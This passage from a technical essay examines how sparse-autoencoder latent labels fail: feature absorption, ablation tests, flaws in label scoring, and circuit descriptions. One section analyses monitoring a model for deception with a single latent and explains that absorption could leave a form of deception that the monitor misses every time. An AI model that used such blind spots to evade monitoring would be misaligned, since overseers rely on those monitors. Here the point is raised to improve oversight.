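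Zero may also be the wrong value for the component along p. Suppose this component averages 1.0 on S-words and 0.4 on other words. Directional ablation sets both to 0, which may be unusual for any word and could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to spelling. Setting the component to 0.4 removes the average difference between S-words and other words with a smaller edit. Some concepts also need several directions, as the earlier weekday experiment suggests, and removing one would leave the others.

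Directional ablation tests whether the model uses a direction, so it can succeed even if the tester has chosen the wrong latents. To test a group G without destroying its members' other contents, the tester can subtract only what the group writes along p:

a′ = a − [Σ f_j(d_j · p)]p, summed over the latents in G

This edit extends Chanin and colleagues' control for "short" to a whole group. In the toy model, it leaves f₂ when both features are present, just as full directional ablation does. On real words, a large gap between this edit and full directional ablation means latents outside the group, the bias or the error term supply the rest of the direction. If ordinary group ablation does much more damage than this narrower edit, the extra damage comes from other things the latents write.

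### When a group is too large to label

A single label can still fit a long list of latents if a simple rule describes them. A group for "starts with S" might contain one general latent and 80 absorbing latents, each for a different S-word. A researcher could check whether each absorbing latent fires on its word and adds the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. The label would apply only to the group's output along that direction, because each absorbing latent also encodes other information about its word.

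A group is much harder to interpret when its latents are grouped only because a search procedure selected them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* also used an automatic method to find the latents needed to change a city's country, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan. It selected 2,828 latents in the TopK autoencoder, 3,654 in the Matryoshka one and 12,900 in the ReLU one, about a fifth of the ReLU autoencoder's latents. Nobody could check that many descriptions by hand, and the label "country" would explain little about why any particular latent was in the set.

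The number of latents active at once also puts a practical limit on the size of the group, as it did for Makelov and colleagues' edits of 32 latents. If a group regularly includes 60 of the 80 latents that fire on a token, a loss of spelling after ablation would be unsurprising, and other abilities would probably suffer too. A tester can stop adding latents when the next ones damage the target behaviour on new inputs no more than matched random latents do, or when other abilities begin to decline as fast as the target behaviour.

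Even a group of manageable size may not keep the same members when the wording changes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and compared the sets of active latents before and after. The changes in these sets didn't match human judgments of the changes in meaning. This evidence is preliminary and concerns all active latents rather than groups chosen by ablation, but is a good reason to repeat a group ablation on reworded inputs before giving the group a general label.

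## What a failed ablation says about the label

A reader can take the label "starts with S" to mean that the latent fires on every S-word, writes the "starts with S" direction, and is the only latent that carries this information. If the behaviour stays intact after the latent is ablated, that result rarely refutes all three claims and sometimes refutes none.

### Which claim fails

Latent 6510 did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could name it. The label is therefore wrong about when the encoder activates the latent, and a tester could see this without any ablation. The label is still right about what the latent writes, because a latent's decoder direction is the same on every input.

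You can't infer when a latent fires from the direction it writes, or vice versa. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove this with a feature of varying strength. One latent fires when the strength is 2 or less, and a second fires when it is above 2. Both write the same direction, and together they reconstruct the feature exactly, but they never fire on the same input. The same label would describe what each one writes, yet zeroing one would change nothing on inputs where the other fires. Two latents can also always fire together but write directions at right angles.

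Only a successful ablation can refute the claim that no other latent carries the information. On "short", ablating latent 1085 did so, together with the control that removed that latent's component along the probe direction. The failed ablation of latent 6510 would not have been enough, because the first-letter information might have been in the error term, with latent 6510 still the only latent to carry it.

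If the latent fires and the behaviour survives the ablation, coverage is fine on that input. The claim about what the latent writes is in doubt only if removing the whole "starts with S" direction also makes no difference. If removing the direction damages the answer, either another source supplied enough of the direction when the latent was ablated, or later layers compensated for the latent's missing contribution.

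The absorbing latent's label has the opposite fault. "Short" correctly describes when latent 1085 fires but leaves out part of what it writes.

### Why label scores miss the gaps

In SAEBench's automatic label test, Karvonen and colleagues have a language model use a latent's label to predict which of 14 passages activate the latent. Four passages come from places where the latent fires and ten are random, so a passage that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent can appear only by chance among the random ten.

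Suppose a concept appears in one passage in 100 and its latent misses half of those passages. Each random passage then has a 1 in 200 chance of containing a missed case, so ten random passages contain 0.05 missed cases on average. Each missed case makes one of the 14 predictions wrong, so the expected loss is 0.05/14, or about 0.004. An otherwise perfect label would score 0.996 on average, even though the latent's recall was 0.5.

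For a common property such as a first letter, long passages hide the latent's misses. Almost any passage contains an S-word on which the latent fires, so the whole passage counts as activating even if it also contains "short", which the latent misses.

Drawing examples from the full range of activation strengths helps only a little, because absorbed cases have an activation of zero and are never sampled. *DECODE* (2026) takes 20 activating examples per latent from Neuronpedia, five from each quarter of the range, and so includes the weak firings that many labelling methods ignore. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that the top tenth of a latent's activations are the easiest to tell apart from non-activating text, so a label based on them makes the latent look cleaner than it is. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label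 scores to choices in the pipeline. In one of its experiments, each label was based on ten passages drawn from the 100 that activated the latent most strongly.

Some scores hardly depend on the label. In a test called fuzzing, a language model is given an example with certain tokens marked and judges whether they fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined the fuzzing data that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 Small. The activating examples are 17-token windows centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is always marked in them, but it is almost never marked in the non-activating examples. A rule that checked only whether the ninth token was marked scored higher than the language models given the label.

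A test on held-out examples can also give a misleading score when the examples don't represent the whole vocabulary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* searched 36 SAEBench autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B to find, for each letter, the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. This latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most were too broad, and the one for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for B scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score over the full vocabulary was 0.55.

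### Tests of recall and of effect

A test of recall has to start from the label and look for cases where the latent should fire. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that fit the label and five that don't. It takes the latent's highest activation in each text, averages each set of five, and passes the label if the average is higher for the texts that fit. This does test cases where the latent should fire, but a label can pass even if the latent misses most of them. If the latent's highest activation is 10 on one matching text and zero on the other four, the average is 2, which is still higher than an average of zero on the texts that don't fit. Counting the texts that activate the latent, as Tian, Tian and Hu did in the study described at the start, would reveal these misses.

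*SAEExplainer* also tests how the latent affects the model's output by setting it to a high constant value and comparing the results with those from amplifying two randomly chosen latents. An absorbed latent can pass this test easily because amplification adds its direction on every input, including those where it would normally be inactive.

Guo and colleagues prove, for a broad class of models, that activation data alone can't determine what an ablation will do. Natural prompts show how the output changes as activations vary in the usual ways, but an edit may move the activation in a direction in which those prompts never vary. Two models could therefore agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the edit. Gradients supply the missing information. For single-latent ablations that had any effect, gradient estimates had the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, far more often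 than the probe's predictions. They can show, with little compute, whether the model uses what a latent writes. They don't help with coverage, because the estimate and the ablation effect are both zero when the latent is silent.

Makelov and colleagues come closest to testing coverage and effect together. They gave each latent the description with the highest F1 score, which penalizes missed cases, and allowed combined descriptions such as "Mary is the answer and comes first". They then tested removing the latents that scored at least 0.6, and separately tested keeping only those latents. With autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts, removing the well-described latents often caused much of the expected damage, and keeping only those latents preserved much of the performance. Labels that pass on both coverage and effect deserve much more trust than labels with only a high detection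 score, at least for that task.

Published scores for group ablation are a poor substitute for such a test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked SAEBench's measures for noise between repeated runs, agreement with known features in synthetic data, and the ability to separate early from late stages of training. SCR and TPP, the two measures based on ablating sets of latents, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them to evaluate autoencoders. Comparisons between autoencoder widths and designs that rest on these two scores should therefore carry less weight. The criticism doesn't apply to the original SHIFT experiment, which measured a classifier's accuracy directly.

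### Rewriting the label

After a failed ablation, the tester can usually keep the label's name and add the test results. The record for latent 6510 might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Writes | The "starts with S" direction (cosine with the probe about 0.6) |
| Fires on | Most single-token words that start with S (F1 0.81) |
| Recall and precision | To be stated separately, with the list of test words |
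| Known exceptions | "short" with a leading space |
| Ablation works on | To be measured on words where the latent fires; no effect on "short" |
| Completed by | Latent 1085 on "short", through its component along the probe direction only |
| Tested in | Gemma 2 2B, layer 3, 16,384 latents, L0 of 59, first-letter prompts |

Two entries remain open because an F1 score doesn't determine precision and recall separately, and because the main ablation was on the one word that the latent misses. It is better to show these gaps than to give only the latent's name, which would hide them.

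The record should state whether recall is counted over distinct words in the vocabulary or over occurrences in text. Missing one word barely changes recall over the vocabulary, but it lowers recall over ordinary text by 0.02 if that word makes up 2% of the S-words there. A latent that fires on 160 of 200 randomly chosen words has a measured recall of 0.80, but with a sample of that size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.85. Because recall ignores partial absorption, the record should also give the share of the direction that the general latent writes on each word.

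The list of exceptions may be long and still incomplete. In the autoencoders that *A Geometric View* examined, an absorbing latent was usually tied to a word or a stem and accounted for only about 1% of the general latent's misses. Together, these latents accounted for 50–71%. The remaining misses need a separate entry in the list, because no group of latents has been shown to account for them.

At some point the tester should change the label instead of adding exceptions. In a TopK autoencoder with about 4,000 latents, *A Geometric View* found that the latent for S responded to something more like "s near the start". That label fits the firings better than "starts with S" plus hundreds of exceptions. But a label can also follow the firings too closely. Makelov and colleagues point out that a complete list of the inputs on which a latent fires would have perfect precision and recall, but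 nobody would learn anything from it.

### Whether the fault lies in the training

Chanin and colleagues blame sparse training. Their proof shows that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, and Suvorikova and colleagues extend it to features of unequal strength. Suppose the general feature is c times as strong as the specific one, and all decoder directions have length 1. Representing both with separate latents costs 1 + c per unit of the specific feature, and a merged latent costs √(1 + c²). The saving is

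(1 + c) − √(1 + c²)

For c = 1, this saving is 0.59, or 59% of the sparsity penalty the general latent would have added. For c = 0.12, roughly the ratio between the two components of latent 1085, it is 0.113, or 94% of that penalty. Absorbing a weak general feature into the latent for a strong specific one therefore adds very little penalty, which may be why spelling is so vulnerable to absorption.

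Experiments support the proof, since changing how the autoencoder is trained changes the amount of absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder has fewer gaps on the same Gemma activations, which we would have little reason to expect if the gaps simply reflected how the language model represents words.

*A Geometric View* concludes that absorption can instead be an overlap between the model's own concepts, which don't have to form the hierarchy that people expect. In the TopK autoencoder with the "s near the start" latent, that latent missed 682 S-tokens, and another latent absorbed 306 of them. The second latent seemed to detect the fragment "st", and it also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Across the paper's autoencoders, 99.99% of absorbing latents had firings that neither contained the general latent's firings nor lay inside them, and about half of the absorbing latents' tokens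 didn't start with the relevant letter.

This is good evidence against treating every absorbing latent as a strict child of the general one, but the training objective could still be a cause. Absorption in the toy models persisted when the child feature sometimes appeared without its parent, so it doesn't require strict nesting. The paper's figures also suggest that sparsity contributes. As L0 rose, the probability that the parent's latent fired along with the child's went from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. The label may well have been too simple, and training may also have created gaps in the latent's firing.

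Makelov and colleagues question whether splitting an attribute across latents is a failure. Their autoencoders split the order of two names across ten or more latents. The researchers suggest that this attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the model's activations. People chose it because it is easy to state, and an autoencoder that divides the activations differently could still be working correctly.

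But swapping one of their own supervised directions for another reliably changed the order, so the model does use something that a single direction captures. A description can have the lowest loss and still be awkward for finding or editing that variable. The same holds for absorption, where the merged arrangement has the lower loss, as Chanin and colleagues proved. The disagreement is about whether to aim for low loss, which is the wrong goal for anyone who wants a latent to mean what its label says.

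### Whether there is a right set of latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that any autoencoder has found the correct units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether smaller autoencoders were complete by adding latents from larger ones, a method called stitching. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller autoencoder had missed some information. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and now counts it twice. The experiments used eight autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. Adding some latents raised the error, but adding others lowered it, so the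 smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

To test atomicity, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, fires two for a blue square. An autoencoder with nine latents, one for each combination, fires only one. The second is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue", so removing blue means zeroing three latents, which removes the shapes as well.

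Chanin and colleagues, citing an earlier report on the same method, list "starts with E" among the parts of the "Einstein" latent. We would expect an absorbing latent to contain such a part, but this doesn't prove absorption, which would also require the general latent for E not to fire on the name.

The set of latents an autoencoder learns is also not unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. The label on latent 6510 therefore describes one trained autoencoder, and the exception for "short" may not exist in another.

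Leask and colleagues recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This can help with a split concept, because one size may have the single "starts with L" latent that a researcher wants. It helps less with absorption, since Chanin and colleagues found that no choice of size or sparsity removed it. Even without canonical units, a label can be wrong about a given autoencoder, for example if it implies that a latent fires on "short" when it doesn't.

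### Measuring shares instead of matching latents

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the question of whether two latents are the same with the question of how much of one corresponds to the other. They measure a latent's activity by its energy, the average of its squared activation. For absorption, they compare an autoencoder that keeps the general and specific features in separate latents with one in which a single latent has absorbed the overlap. If h is the general latent's activation in the first autoencoder, the absorbed fraction is

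φ = (average of h², counting only inputs with the specific feature) / (average of h² over all inputs)

In the four-feature toy model, the parent was present in 25% of examples and the child in 5%, always at strength 1, so φ is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. If the parent were twice as strong whenever the child was present, φ would be (4 × 0.05)/(4 × 0.05 + 0.20), or 0.5. The general latent's recall would be 0.8 in both cases, so a tester who reported only recall would miss that half of the latent's energy had moved elsewhere in the second case.

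They estimate these fractions with optimal transport, which finds the plan for moving the energy of one autoencoder's latents onto another's with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving energy between two latents is smaller the more they fire together. In the absorption model, the optimal plan sends a fraction 1 − φ of the general latent's energy to its remaining counterpart and φ to the absorbing latent.

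The fraction of energy two latents share depends on which latent it is measured against. In two small autoencoders trained on the same children's stories with different starting weights, one latent from each responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the first latent shared 98.75% of its energy with the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The second latent covers almost everything the first does, and a good deal more.

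This describes partial correspondence better than a yes or no, and the method works for groups of latents too, but it has limits as a basis for labels. The exact result for φ needs an autoencoder without absorption as a reference, and nobody has one for a real language model. In a full autoencoder, thousands of other latents can account for some of the same energy. A latent's share of the energy can also differ from its share of the effect on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case where the general and specific features push the output in opposite directions. When they match latents by their effects on the output, the optimal plan no longer gives φ. A tester could use shares of energy to choose which latents to group, but would still have to ablate the group.

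### Detecting a behaviour with one latent

Someone monitoring a model might want a single latent that fires whenever the model is biased or deceptive. Chanin and colleagues say absorption would matter in such cases. However, they tested only spelling, where single latents did worse than a linear probe.

Average recall understates this problem because absorption concentrates a latent's misses in particular kinds of case. If a latent with a recall of 0.8 missed cases independently, it would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of missing the same behaviour five times in a row. But if a model's deception always took a form that had its own narrow latent, the general deception latent could miss it every time, and monitoring it for longer wouldn't help.

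Choosing an autoencoder with a higher L0 tends to raise recall and lower precision. If the behaviour occurs in one response in 1,000, a latent that catches 95% of cases but also fires on 5% of responses without it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. With enough labelled examples, a probe is the better detector. Latents are appealing because they need no labelled examples, but nobody can measure a latent's recall without them. A latent with an untested label can reasonably be used to find examples for people to read, but its failure to fire is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

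### Describing a circuit with a few latents

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that together produce a behaviour. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption may make circuits much larger than expected, but the problem depends on whether the circuit covers many prompts or one. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the output measure by about 6 on "short". Averaged over 500 S-words, that effect is only 0.012, so almost any threshold would exclude the latent from a circuit covering all of them. That circuit would contain the general latent and do well on average, but it would fail to explain "short".

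A circuit for the single prompt about "short" would include latent 1085, probably ranked first. The latent's label would suggest that the model uses the word's meaning to find the letter. A circuit for another S-word would show latent 6510 in the same role. A reader could easily conclude that the model spells the two words by different methods, although it reads the same direction in both cases.

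Small circuits can still work in some cases. Makelov and colleagues found that, with autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts, choosing which latents to edit by their labels worked nearly as well as letting an algorithm choose them without labels. Autoencoders trained on general web text again needed many latents. For a task like spelling, one remedy is to draw a single node for the "starts with S" direction and list under it every latent that writes it, with the words on which each one does. Readers can then check the circuit's accuracy word by word.
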